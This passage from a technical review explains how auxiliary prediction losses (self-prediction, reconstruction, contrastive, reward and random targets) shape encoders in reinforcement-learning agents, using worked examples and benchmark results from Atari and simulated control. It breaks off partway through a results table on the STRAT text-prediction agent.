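A switch that flips with probability q has an eigenvector that is +1 in one position and −1 in the other. Starting from the +1 position, the expected value after one step is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, so the eigenvalue is 0.5 for the rewarded switch and 0.95 for the background switch. The two switches together have four joint states and four eigenvectors, and each joint eigenvalue is the product of one eigenvalue from each switch.

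| Pattern across the four states | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Background switch | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Rewarded switch | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Product of the two switches | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |

An encoder with two features keeps the constant and the background, so its features contain no information about the rewarded switch. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of a state is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.82 when this switch is in its good position and −1.82 when it is in its bad position. The best estimate is the average of the two, 0, whatever the background's position. Every value estimate is therefore off by 1.82, while an encoder with three features could get them all right.

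Reconstruction fails in the same way here. The transition matrix is symmetric because each flip is equally likely in both directions, and the leading eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues are also its leading singular vectors. Voelcker and colleagues proved the general version of this result for an irrelevant process with more large eigenvalues than the relevant one.

Pure noise does less damage in this model. If the background flipped with probability 0.5, its eigenvalue would be 0, and the encoder would use its second feature for the rewarded switch. The encoder is vulnerable to distractions that are highly predictable, unlike the curious agents described earlier, which were vulnerable to ones they couldn't predict.

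### Adding the main task

The comparison changes when the main loss trains the encoder too. Suppose the agent on the ledge receives a reward of 1 at every step until it falls. The value of the ledge is again 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.82, and the pit is worth 0. The value head can represent both values with a single feature that is 1 on the ledge and 0 in the pit.

The forward model multiplies this feature by 0.5, which gives 0 for the pit, the correct answer, and 0.5 for the ledge, the average of the two possible outcomes. The self-prediction loss therefore doesn't change the encoder, and neither does the TD loss, since the values are correct.

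Reconstruction does push the encoder to change the feature in the pit. A feature of 0 there makes the linear decoder output zeros, although the next state is certain to be the pit. The encoder could lower this error by raising the feature, but that would make the value estimate worse.

Voelcker and colleagues proved that, when the reward is a combination of at most k eigenvectors, self-prediction and TD learning together have a resting point with no error in the value estimates. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches this point, and they left open whether it is stable. Without the TD loss, the ledge feature is unstable and drifts towards the constant.

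They also state that reconstruction combined with TD learning always leaves some value error when the reward depends on eigenvectors outside the leading singular vectors. Their proof considers only the minimum of the reconstruction loss, and the guarantee fails for the two switches. If the features are the constant and the rewarded switch, the remaining reconstruction error involves only patterns unrelated to those features, so it does not change them. The advantage of self-prediction is clearer in cases like the ledge, where the matrix is not symmetric and the eigenvector that determines the reward is not a singular vector.

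### Five small games

Voelcker and colleagues tested these predictions on MinAtar, five simplified Atari games played on a 10 × 10 grid. They used a DQN with a nonlinear network and a policy that improved during training, so the tests went well beyond what the theory covers. They averaged results over 30 runs of each agent, far more than most experiments in this field.

As an auxiliary loss, self-prediction did better than reconstruction in three of the five games. Adding either loss never made the agent worse than the plain DQN and often made it better. When the researchers blocked the gradient from the main loss, so that only the auxiliary loss trained the encoder, reconstruction did clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn any relevant features in several games. Both results fit the linear theory.

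In Seaquest, though, reconstruction worked much better alone than alongside the main loss, and alone it matched the agent that combined self-prediction with Q-learning. Seaquest has the sparsest reward of the five games, and Voelcker and colleagues suggest that features learned only from the observed transitions may lead to a better policy there. The theory compares the possible end points of training and does not cover an agent whose main loss provides a poor signal for most of training.

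The theory's predictions were less accurate for altered observations. Scrambling each frame with a fixed random matrix made every agent perform much worse, including those trained with self-prediction. Self-prediction recovered more of the original performance than reconstruction or plain DQN in only two games, Seaquest and Freeway. One likely reason is that the encoder's convolutional layer relies on neighbouring cells being related, and scrambling destroys that relation.

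They also tested two kinds of distraction. Self-prediction had a small advantage in some games when they added channels of random noise to the observation. Adding a structured distraction, two copies of Freeway controlled by random actions, made learning much harder, as the two-switch example would suggest, and stopped it completely in several cases. Neither auxiliary loss was clearly better with this second distraction. The researchers didn't compute the eigenvalues of these games, so the experiment doesn't establish that predictable patterns displaced the useful features.

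The results also depended on the benchmark. On 15 simulated control tasks, which usually reward the agent at every step, self-prediction did better than it had in MinAtar, even when it was the only loss training the encoder. When a simulated humanoid was added as a structured distraction, agents made real progress on only seven of the 15 tasks. Across 10 runs per agent, self-prediction appeared to be best on three of those seven and behind on one.

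### Reward as an anchor

Schwarzer and colleagues had guessed that the main loss helps prevent collapse. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, proved a version of this for a network that predicts its own features and has a head that predicts the current reward. They used neither a stopped gradient nor a target network. (JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a common name for networks trained by self-prediction.)

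The theorem covers deterministic environments and assumes that training reduces both losses to zero. Suppose the encoder gave two observations the same vector. The network would then predict the same reward for both and the same next vector after any action, and so the same rewards after any sequence of actions. If the real rewards ever differed, one of these predictions would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption of zero loss. The encoder must therefore give different vectors to any two observations that can lead to different rewards under the same actions.

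Yu and colleagues tested this on images containing zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and the reward is 1 for one particular count and 0 for all the others. The encoder needs at least nine different vectors, even though the reward has only two values. If the rewarded count is four, for example, the encoder has to separate two from three, because adding one object to three earns the reward and adding one to two doesn't. The same reasoning applies to the other counts.

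The trained encoder formed nine clusters, and a decoder could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions from them. With the self-prediction loss alone, all images collapsed into one cluster. With the reward loss alone, the encoder separated the images only roughly, into those with zero to two, three to five, and six to eight objects.

For these plots, Yu and colleagues chose the moment when the clusters were most compact. At other times, some clusters spread into large blobs. The theorem allows this because it requires different situations to have different vectors but doesn't require equivalent ones to share a vector. It also doesn't cover an encoder too small to reduce both losses to zero, which is the case the linear theory addresses.

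### Small networks and small batches

In *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) found that prediction helped small networks most. The example with two switches might suggest the opposite, since the trouble there comes from having too few features. Their agent had to find a hidden reward on an 8 × 8 grid, which it saw from above. Alongside Q-learning, it predicted its own next features, and an additional loss term pushed apart the features of randomly chosen pairs of observations to prevent collapse.

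When the encoder's output vector was large enough, agents learned the task with or without prediction, although prediction made learning faster. Prediction made a bigger difference when the vector was small or when the encoder or value network was shallow. Pushing features apart without predicting anything didn't provide this benefit, so the agent must have benefited from learning how positions connect. Agents without an auxiliary loss had more encoder output units that never became active, which suggests that these agents were wasting some of their limited capacity. The learning curves are averages over 45 runs.

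The two results are compatible if the effect of prediction depends on what the predictable features contain. On this grid, the agent's position is the only thing to predict, and the value also depends on it, so prediction directs a small encoder towards useful information. In the example with two switches, prediction directs the encoder towards the background. Fang and Stachenfeld did not add a distracting background to their grid, so they did not test this explanation. They did find that the benefit disappeared as they made the agent's movements more random.

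After training, they also moved the reward, froze the encoder and retrained only the value network. Agents that had learned to predict further ahead adapted faster to the new goal. Their features reflected the layout of the whole grid, whereas one-step prediction tended to preserve only which positions were close to each other.

The amount of data can matter as well as the size of the network. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) tests REPPO, a newer algorithm for continuous control, by removing its components one at a time, including a self-prediction loss. At REPPO's usual setting, which collects about 131,000 steps of new experience before each round of updates, removing self-prediction had little effect on average performance. Removing it did more harm when REPPO collected about 33,000 steps per round.

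The average combines environments where the auxiliary loss was crucial for learning with others where it was harmful. The researchers suspect that the loss preserves information in the value network when reward provides little information, and interferes with learning when reward is already a good guide. They did not test this explanation, and they advise developers to check whether the loss helps on their own task.

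### Predicting both

An agent can use both reconstruction and self-prediction. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines them in OG-SPR, an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from images. OG-SPR predicts the next image, its own features five steps ahead, and the sum of the next few rewards.

Simply adding the losses did not work well. Liu and colleagues suspected that self-prediction constrained the shared representation too tightly, because the representation itself had to match the next features. They therefore inserted two linear layers, called adapters, one after the image encoder and one between the shared representation and the self-prediction target. The table gives results on 28 tasks after 500,000 steps, with five runs per task. The maximum raw score is 1,000. Relative scores compare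 each agent with DrQ-v2, which has no predictive loss and scores 1. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the tasks.

| Version | Mean raw score | Mean relative score | Interquartile mean of relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete OG-SPR | 626 | 5.05 | 1.61 |
| No observation prediction | 615 | 4.29 | 1.63 |
| No self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| Both predictions, no adapters | 597 | 3.73 | 1.39 |

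Without adapters, the agent that predicted both observations and its own features had a lower raw score than either agent that predicted only one. With adapters, predicting both gave the highest raw score, but it was only slightly higher than the score for self-prediction without observation prediction, and the interquartile mean did not improve. Most of the benefit in this agent seems to come from self-prediction.

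A few tasks on which DrQ-v2 hardly learns inflate the mean relative score of 5.05. On the humanoid walking task, for instance, DrQ-v2 scored 2 points and OG-SPR scored 15, both close to complete failure. The gains on such tasks became substantial with longer training. After 2 million steps, OG-SPR scored 316 on the same task, and the best competing agent scored 54.

Liu and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the positions and movements of the body's parts. The version with only self-prediction generally encoded the current state more accurately, while the version with only observation prediction generally did better on the next state. The complete agent came close to the self-prediction version on the current state and often fell between the two versions on the next state.

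On the Atari benchmark that SPR became known for, combining the losses helped less. OG-SPR's mean score was 81% of the human score, compared with 66% for SPR, 90% for a newer agent based on self-prediction and 93% for one based on observation prediction. The four agents' interquartile means were between 40% and 43%, with SPR, by then six years old, slightly ahead.

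## Robot control from images: testing and choosing auxiliary losses

SPR and many similar agents train on slightly altered copies of the images they see, so part of their success may come from the altered images rather than the auxiliary loss. Researchers have separated the two effects in simulated robot control and found that altering the images can produce most of the improvement by itself. An auxiliary loss for these tasks therefore has to improve on reinforcement learning with altered images, not just on plain reinforcement learning.

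Most of this work uses the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with movable joints. In six standard tasks, the agent must spin an object with a finger, swing up a pole on a cart, reach a target, make a cheetah run, make a walker walk, and catch a ball in a cup. It sees the last three camera frames, chooses continuous forces, and can earn at most 1,000 points per episode.

The usual algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and favours policies that keep some randomness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), SAC averaged 774 points after 100,000 steps when it received joint positions and velocities, but only 152 when it received images. The images contain much of the same information, so the main difficulty is training the encoder to extract it.

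### Matching two crops of the same image

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, added a contrastive loss to SAC. For each stored observation of 100 × 100 pixels, CURL cuts out two random patches of 84 × 84 pixels. The encoder turns one patch into a vector q, and a slowly changing copy of the encoder turns the other into a vector k₊. The agent then has to pick out k₊ from among the vectors kⱼ of all the observations in the batch:

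L = −log [exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σⱼ exp(qᵀWkⱼ)]

W is a learned matrix used to score how well two vectors match. If a batch has three observations, with scores of 2 for the correct one and 1 and 0 for the others, the correct one gets a probability of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. In a real batch of 512 observations, an encoder that can't tell them apart has a loss of log 512 ≈ 6.24.

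To reduce the loss, the encoder has to represent whatever distinguishes this moment from the others, wherever the patch lies. CURL crops all three frames of an observation at the same place, so movement between frames can also help identify that moment. A version that compared single frames did worse in most tasks, though not in reaching the target or catching the ball.

CURL averaged 560 points after 100,000 steps, far more than SAC with plain images. But CURL's SAC agent also trained on cropped images, so the contrastive loss was only one of two changes.

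### Shifting the image and nothing else

In the same month, two groups presented agents that alter the images without adding an auxiliary loss. Laskin and colleagues, including all three of CURL's creators, introduced RAD. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) introduced DrQ in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*. The table gives scores after 100,000 steps, and those for the three newer agents are averages over ten runs.

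| Task | SAC, plain images | CURL | RAD | DrQ | SAC, joint positions and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger | 224 | 767 | 856 | 901 | 811 |
| Pole on a cart | 200 | 582 | 828 | 759 | 835 |
| Reaching | 136 | 538 | 826 | 601 | 746 |
| Cheetah | 130 | 299 | 447 | 344 | 616 |
| Walker | 127 | 403 | 504 | 612 | 891 |
| Ball in cup | 97 | 769 | 840 | 913 | 746 |
| Average | 152 | 560 | 717 | 688 | 774 |

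Both agents beat CURL in every task. The gap narrowed with more training. After 500,000 steps, RAD averaged 898 points and CURL 847.

The contrastive loss can still teach the encoder something useful. Srinivas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which the contrastive loss used cropped images but SAC saw uncropped ones. After 500,000 steps, the scores were on average twice those of SAC without the loss. Cropping SAC's images as well improved most tasks further. The loss and the crops each help a plain agent, but the loss seems to add little when the agent already trains on altered images.

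Researchers disagree about why such small changes matter so much. DrQ pads each image by four pixels on every side, then crops it back to its original size at one of 81 possible positions. It also averages its value targets and value losses over two such shifts. Kostrikov and colleagues argue that shifting prevents overfitting. When they trained SAC with encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million weights, the larger encoders did worse, and random shifts removed most of the difference.

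*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that the camera in these tasks follows the agent, so learning to ignore shifts should help little in itself. The researchers trained DrQ-v2, DrQ's successor, on the cheetah task and turned the shifts off after 500,000 steps. Performance improved slightly, whereas an agent that never had shifts failed to make consistent progress. They conclude that shifts mainly counter instability early in training, a benefit that other researchers have attributed to auxiliary losses.

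Unlike a contrastive loss, image shifts only alter the input to the main loss, so they can't train an encoder before the agent has found any reward. Srinivas and colleagues expect RAD and DrQ to do better when reward is plentiful, but recommend CURL for learning features without reward. In support, they report that when they blocked the main loss from updating the convolutional layers, the agent still learned nearly optimal policies in most tasks, but did much worse with the cheetah.

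### Nineteen losses with the same crops

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, extended this comparison to 19 auxiliary methods, each using a single loss or a hand-made pair of losses. Every method used SAC and the same random cropping, which reduced images from 100 × 100 to 84 × 84 pixels. They trained each agent ten times for 100,000 steps on the six tasks.

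The relative score combines an agent's results on the six tasks by adding up how many standard deviations it scored above or below the average agent in each. An agent that is one standard deviation above average in two tasks and average in the rest has a relative score of 2. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent | Relative score | Points, cheetah task |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no crops | −8.87 | 121 |
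| SAC, crops only | 0.99 | 172 |
| CURL | 1.13 | 215 |
| DINO (matches two crops without using other images for contrast) | 3.96 | 198 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.57 | 292 |
| Action prediction | 2.30 | 172 |
| Reward prediction, from the observation and action | 3.83 | 279 |
| Prediction of the next features | −6.20 | 1 |
| SimSiam (like DINO, but without a slowly changing encoder) | −12.54 | 1 |
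| RAD | 5.31 | 388 |
| DrQ | 6.03 | 360 |

Eleven of the 19 methods did no better than the crops alone, and none matched RAD or DrQ. CURL's advantage over the crops was negligible. The other eight methods beat the crops, some by a clear margin, so a well-chosen loss could still help an agent trained with this kind of crop.

Cropping mattered at least as much as the auxiliary loss. When Li and colleagues cut the patches from images of 88 × 88 pixels instead of 100 × 100, SAC's score on the cheetah task rose from 172 to 355 without any auxiliary loss. No single loss raised it that far. The same change lowered the score on the walker task from 422 to 192. Testing a loss at only one image size can therefore make it look more useful than it is.

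Li and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to tune the weights of six losses and the crop sizes together. Searching on all six tasks at once produced a combination with a relative score of 5.50, slightly above RAD but below DrQ, even though the comparison used the same tasks as the search.

The ranking changed in other environments. On seven Atari games, with 20 runs each, cropping made the baseline worse overall, and only image reconstruction clearly improved on it. When a real robot arm had to reach a cube, agents trained on unaltered images failed, and cropping alone did better than CURL, DrQ or a combination of losses found by search.

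### Searching a space of losses

Li and colleagues combined losses that people had already designed. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) instead built losses from scratch by choosing which parts of the agent's experience to predict and which parts to predict them from.

Each candidate loss uses a short sequence of states s, actions a and rewards r, where a state is the agent's observation at that step. One subset of the sequence is the source and another is the target. The encoder processes the states in the source, a slowly changing copy of the encoder processes any states in the target, and a small network predicts the target from the source. For example, predicting {sₜ₊₁} from {sₜ, aₜ} is latent self-prediction, and predicting {aₜ} from {sₜ, sₜ₊₁} is action prediction.

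The longest sequences cover 11 steps, or 33 items. Each item can be in the source, the target, both or neither, which gives 4³³ ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Including shorter sequences and ten ways to measure the error brings the total to about 7.5 × 10²⁰ losses. Early tests showed that squared error usually worked best, so the researchers dropped the other nine measures.

The search started with 100 candidates, many of which contained familiar patterns such as predicting the next state or the reward. At each stage, the researchers trained an agent with every candidate and ranked the losses by the area under the learning curve over 500,000 steps. They kept the best 25 and created a new generation from them:

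- half came from randomly adding or removing items in an existing loss
- a fifth combined two existing losses
- a tenth had a longer or shorter sequence
- a fifth were entirely random.

They ran this search separately on the cheetah, reaching and walker tasks, with a budget of 16,000 GPU hours for each. They trained each candidate only once, so a lucky run could put a mediocre loss near the top. To guard against this, they repeatedly retrained the five best losses from one stage of the cheetah search on all three tasks and chose the one that did best.

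The winning loss is

L = ‖h(g(sₜ₊₁), aₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₃) − (rₜ, rₜ₊₁, g′(sₜ₊₂), g′(sₜ₊₃))‖

where g is the encoder, g′ its slowly changing copy and h the prediction network. From one state and three actions, the agent predicts its features one and two steps later and two rewards.

A person would probably not have chosen all of these items. The reward rₜ belongs to the step before the source state, so the agent has to infer something about the past. The action aₜ₊₃ comes after everything in the target and can't affect it. It can still help the prediction because the agent chose it in response to sₜ₊₃, so it gives information about that state. The researchers did not test which items were necessary.

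### How well the winner transferred

After 100,000 steps, the winning loss beat CURL on all six tasks, including the three that the search had not used. On those three, it scored 872 to CURL's 767 with the finger, 815 to 582 with the pole, and 862 to 769 with the ball. It also beat CURL and DrQ on 26 Atari games, where it was used with a different learning algorithm.

The winning loss compares less favourably with RAD. It averaged 714 over the six control tasks after 100,000 steps and 881 after 500,000, while Laskin and colleagues reported 717 and 898 for RAD. These results come from separate experiments that altered the images in different ways, so small differences mean little. The winning loss clearly improved on CURL with the same crops, but finding it took a lot of computation, and it performed about as well as RAD, which had reached that level by altering images more effectively.

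The loss may be more valuable when the agent receives joint positions and velocities instead of images. It beat every baseline on 12 of 18 tasks with these inputs. A new search on such inputs took another 5,000 GPU hours and found a loss that beat them all on 16. The gains were largest for a simulated humanoid. After a million steps, agents with the two losses found by search scored 286 and 329 points at standing up, and none of the baselines scored more than 9.

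### What the search reveals about familiar losses

The search also produced a large collection of losses with known scores. The researchers compared the average score of losses with a given pattern to the average of those without it. Two of their pattern names are easy to confuse. "Inverse dynamics" means predicting the earlier state from the action and the later state, while "action inference" means action prediction. The table gives the differences, and † marks those with a p-value below 0.05.

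| Task and input | Next state | Earlier state | Reward | Action | Current state | More states in target than in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, images | +1.3 | −3.5 | −31.2† | −76.0† | +42.4† | +80.1† |
| Reaching, images | +28.3† | +8.4 | +37.8† | +3.4 | +70.7† | +2.0 |
| Walker, images | +22.2 | −48.6† | −8.1 | +29.9† | +13.9 | +73.6† |
| Cheetah, numbers | +94.2† | −23.7† | −33.3† | −109.3† | −50.2† | +188.1† |
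| Hopper, numbers | +15.5† | −16.5† | −11.3† | −32.1† | −25.7† | +19.8† |
| Quadruped, numbers | −28.1 | −18.2 | −114.2† | −105.4† | −82.1† | +75.2† |

Losses that predicted the next state did better in five of the six tasks, though the difference was significant in only three. Losses that predicted more states than they received as input did better in all six, significantly in five. With numerical inputs, reward prediction and action prediction were associated with lower scores in every case.

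Predicting the features of the current state from that same state was associated with higher scores when the inputs were images and lower scores when they were numbers. The researchers suggest that cropping explains the difference. With cropped images, the encoder can learn from this loss to ignore the position of the crop, much as it does in CURL. The numerical inputs were unaltered, so the encoder had no similar variation to learn to ignore.

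These correlations come from an evolving population, not controlled experiments. Related losses share most of their items, so they are not independent samples, and the p-values probably overstate the evidence. A pattern can also look good because it often occurs alongside another that helps.

The good results for predicting the next state seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose version ruined learning in several tasks. Their features may have collapsed, which can happen when self-prediction lacks the right safeguards, and such details of a loss can matter more than what it is meant to predict.

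### Tasks without a camera

A smaller but more controlled experiment supports the finding about numerical inputs. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues, 2023) compared predicting the next reward, the next observation, and the change between consecutive observations. The comparison used five simulated environments, with five runs of each agent.

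In this design, a separate network learns only from the auxiliary task. It turns a short list of observed numbers into a much longer one. For a simulated cheetah, for example, the list grows from 17 numbers to 257. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then takes the longer list as input. The original numbers stay in the list, so the auxiliary task can't remove any information.

On a simple pendulum with three inputs, the auxiliary tasks made almost no difference. On a one-legged hopper, they sped up learning with one algorithm but not with the other. On the cheetah and a humanoid, they clearly improved learning speed and final return. Predicting the next observation worked about as well as predicting the change from the current one, and both beat reward prediction in the harder environments.

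Lange and colleagues suggest that predicting reward is partly redundant, because the agent already learns from reward through the main loss, and that a reward, being a single number, carries less information than a whole observation. The larger network alone can't explain their results, because the agents that predicted reward had the same network.

The hardest environment was a robot arm that had to slide a puck to a distant goal. The reward stays constant until the arm hits the puck, so at first there was nothing to learn from predicting it. The TD3 algorithm made no progress without an auxiliary task, but partly solved the environment with either of the two tasks that predict observations. The other algorithm, SAC, did not benefit in the same way. Adding hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as if the puck's final position had been the goal, made the task much easier.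 With it, the auxiliary tasks gave TD3 no further advantage, though they made SAC more reliable.

Lange and colleagues could not test action prediction because their design would have made the next observation an input to the value estimate, and the gradient that trains the policy can't pass back through the environment that produces that observation. An ordinary auxiliary head doesn't have this problem, because the value estimate doesn't use the head's inputs.

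### Predicting things that mean nothing

Every loss so far trains the agent to predict something a designer could name. Zheng and colleagues, whose random predictions rivalled pixel control, tested whether the target has to be nameable. Their agent divides the Atari screen into 16 patches and applies the same random linear function to each. The target feature is how much the function's output changes from one frame to the next.

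A random network of questions then combines these features over time. One question might be how much patch 3 will change after the first action, plus how much patch 7 will change after the second, if the agent goes left now and fires next. The agent learns the answers by TD learning. Suppose it goes left, patch 3 changes by 0.2, and its current estimate for the rest of the question is 0.5. The target is then 0.7. If the agent takes any other action, this prediction isn't updated. In a game with 18 actions, the agent learns 2,320 predictions of this kind, looking up to about eight actions ahead.

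The structure of the predictions mattered even though their content was random. Zheng and colleagues compared versions of them on six Atari games while blocking the main loss from training the encoder. Predictions only one action deep did worst in every game, and predictions that ignored the actions did worse than those that depended on them.

A small grid world shows why it helps to predict several actions ahead. The agent observed a 7 × 7 room, and its encoder was trained only to predict whether the agent would bump into a wall. Predictions for a single action are the same for every square away from the walls, so they don't train the encoder to tell those squares apart. Predictions for sequences of three actions distinguished enough squares for the value estimate to become as accurate as with ordinary training. One random feature worked less well than the wall feature, but 64 random features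 matched it.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, used random reward functions for a related purpose. Each extra head predicts the return the agent's policy would earn if the reward were a random function of the agent's observations. These random rewards differ between states from the start, unlike a sparse reward, and they found the extra heads useful in games where real reward was rare. Their theory connects the resulting features to the transitions between states, as the analysis of self-prediction did with eigenvectors.

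A target therefore doesn't need to mean anything to a person or relate to the main task, but it must depend on the environment in a way that forces the encoder to separate situations with different futures. This also helps explain why CURL, which only identifies the present observation, lowered performance in Zheng and colleagues' long Atari runs, although it had helped agents with very little experience. They suggest it did so because it doesn't capture the distant future.

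Random targets still involve design choices. Zheng and colleagues chose patches, changes between frames and sequences of actions, all of which suit video games. A large set of random predictions is also likely to include irrelevant ones, which could take up capacity in a small encoder.

### Finding tasks during training

An agent could also improve its auxiliary tasks while it learns. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) does this with meta-gradients. A second network proposes the prediction targets, and the agent trains on them for a few updates. The method then measures the main loss on new data, computes how a small change in the targets would have changed it, and adjusts the second network to lower that loss.

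In the one-weight network described at the start, an auxiliary target of 2 moved the encoder's weight from 0.5 to 0.65. Suppose the main loss is ½(w − 0.2)², so the best weight is 0.2. Raising the target by 0.1 would have raised the new weight by 0.01 and the main loss by about 0.0045. The meta-gradient therefore lowers the target, and after repeated adjustments the target moves the weight towards 0.2. In a real network, the calculation must go back through several updates of all the shared weights, which takes a lot of memory and computation.

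Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2022) took a simpler approach in *Auxiliary Task Discovery through Generate-and-Test*. Their agent continually creates new auxiliary tasks, estimates how useful each task's features are for the main task, and replaces the least useful tasks. This worked better than a fixed set of random tasks. Unlike the automated loss search, the method doesn't need to train a new agent for every candidate, but it could discard a task too early if the benefits take time to appear.

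Even a fixed target leaves the designer with a choice of policy. A prediction of how much a patch of the screen will change over the next hundred steps depends on what the agent does in that time. In *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022), Rafiee and colleagues compared four policies:

- acting at random
- usually repeating the previous action
- following the policy for the main task
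- acting greedily to maximise the predicted quantity, as in pixel control.

They trained an encoder on the predictions, froze it, and trained a new agent on its output in two simple physics tasks and two grid worlds. Most policies, including the random one, gave better results than no pre-training. When the agent predicted changes in its observations, the greedy policy helped most in every environment. The main-task policy was often among the least useful, and in one case it made the agent worse than the baseline.

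This agrees with Jaderberg and colleagues' finding that controlling pixels worked better than predicting how they would change. However, the policy in these experiments also collected the training data. A good main-task policy goes almost straight to the goal and collects little data from elsewhere, while greedy policies for many different quantities visit a wider range of situations. The advantage could therefore come from the data rather than from what the encoder learned to predict.

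### When the gradients disagree

After choosing an auxiliary task, the designer must also choose a weight for its loss. Srinivas and colleagues gave CURL's contrastive loss the same weight as the main loss in every control task, but reduced the weight to 0.05 in four of the 26 Atari games.

Averaging a loss can also implicitly weight its parts. Li and colleagues trained one agent to predict its next features and the next reward, and averaged the error over all the outputs. With 50 features and one reward, the reward got only about 2% of the weight. When they weighted the two predictions equally, the score rose from 12 to 216 on the cheetah task and from 636 to 882 on the reaching task. If the features had been collapsing, a stronger reward loss would have helped prevent it, as in Yu and colleagues' theorem.

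An auxiliary loss can slow progress on the main loss or even reverse it. Suppose that, for two shared weights, the gradient of the main loss is (1, 0) and that of the auxiliary loss is (−0.6, 0.8). If the auxiliary loss is multiplied by λ and added to the main loss, the combined gradient is (1 − 0.6λ, 0.8λ). A gradient descent step with a small learning rate η then changes the main loss by about −η(1 − 0.6λ), because only the first weight affects the main loss at this point. With λ = 1, the main loss still falls, but only 40% as fast as without the auxiliary task. It rises once λ exceeds 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

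In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) proposed checking for this conflict at every update. Their method computes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is −0.6 in the example. If the cosine is negative, the agent ignores the auxiliary gradient for that update. If the cosine is positive, the agent uses the auxiliary gradient, either in full or scaled in proportion to the cosine.

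This check prevents an auxiliary task from pulling the shared weights against the main gradient, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. It is least informative before the first reward, when an agent most needs help, because the main gradient is then mostly noise. In a network with a million shared weights, two unrelated gradients typically have a cosine of about 0.001, positive or negative, and a different batch of data can easily change the sign. The check also applies only to the next update. Learning to recognise walls, for example, might raise the main loss slightly now but make navigation much easier later.

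Ignoring the whole auxiliary gradient also wastes information, because its second component, 0.8 in the example, doesn't conflict with the main loss. Yu, Kumar and colleagues remove only the conflicting part in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). Applying their projection to the auxiliary gradient alone turns (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). With λ = 1, the combined gradient is then (1, 0.8), and to first order the main loss falls as fast as it would without the auxiliary task.

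Lin, Baweja and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Auxiliary Task Weighting for Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust the weights according to how much each task helps reduce the main loss over several updates. This captures longer-term effects than a single gradient comparison does, but it still relies on the main loss to judge how useful each task is.

More elaborate methods may not be worth using. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding the losses matched or beat several specialised methods when combined with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. Their experiments included reinforcement learning, but all the tasks mattered equally. An agent with one main task can neglect the others, so gating might still help it.

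## Agents that predict text: state descriptions, explanations and the environment's next reply

An auxiliary target can also be text. One sentence can describe the agent's position, its goal and why its last choice was wrong, which would otherwise take several labels. An agent built on a language model doesn't need an extra head for this, because the model already predicts text.

### A description in five lines

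*State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) introduced STRAT, which adds a text-prediction head to an agent that solves grid-world puzzles. The agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid but sees only a 5 × 5 window. Each puzzle has a goal, such as standing near a purple square, and rules by which objects turn into other objects. The agent receives neither the goal nor the rules. It earns a reward only if it reaches the goal within 243 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/243, so success at step 100 earns 0.63.

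At every step, the head predicts a description with five fixed lines:

| Line | What varies | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Coordinates and direction | Simulator |
| Goal | The puzzle's goal | The puzzle's hidden definition |
| Subgoal | The current step towards the goal | A plan computed from the hidden rules |
| Last action | The action, and whether it brought the agent closer, farther or neither | The agent's own record and value estimates |
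| Inventory | The object the agent carries, if any | Simulator |

A program finds the subgoals by working backwards from the goal. For example, if the goal object appears only when a ball touches a box, the agent first has to fetch the ball.

The progress label comes from the agent's own value estimate. It is "closer" if the estimate rose by more than 0.00001 after the action, "farther" if it fell by more than that, and "same" otherwise. Early in training, the value estimates are mostly noise, so the label is too. The agent receives its direction and last action as inputs, so the head only has to copy those words. The position, goal and subgoal are supervised targets, like the enemy label in Doom.

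The description has 90 tokens (words, numbers or punctuation marks), and 66 of them never change. The loss is the average cross-entropy over all 90,

L = −(1/90) Σ log p(yᵢ | hₜ),

where yᵢ is the correct token at position i and hₜ is the output of the agent's memory. Once the head has learned the fixed tokens, they contribute almost nothing to the sum but still count in the average. If the other 24 have an average loss of 1, the total is only 24/90 ≈ 0.27. The policy never receives the description as an input.

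### Results by difficulty

Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with an otherwise identical PPO agent on 60 puzzles, 15 of each type. They trained every agent for 10 million steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

| Type | What the agent must do | Result |
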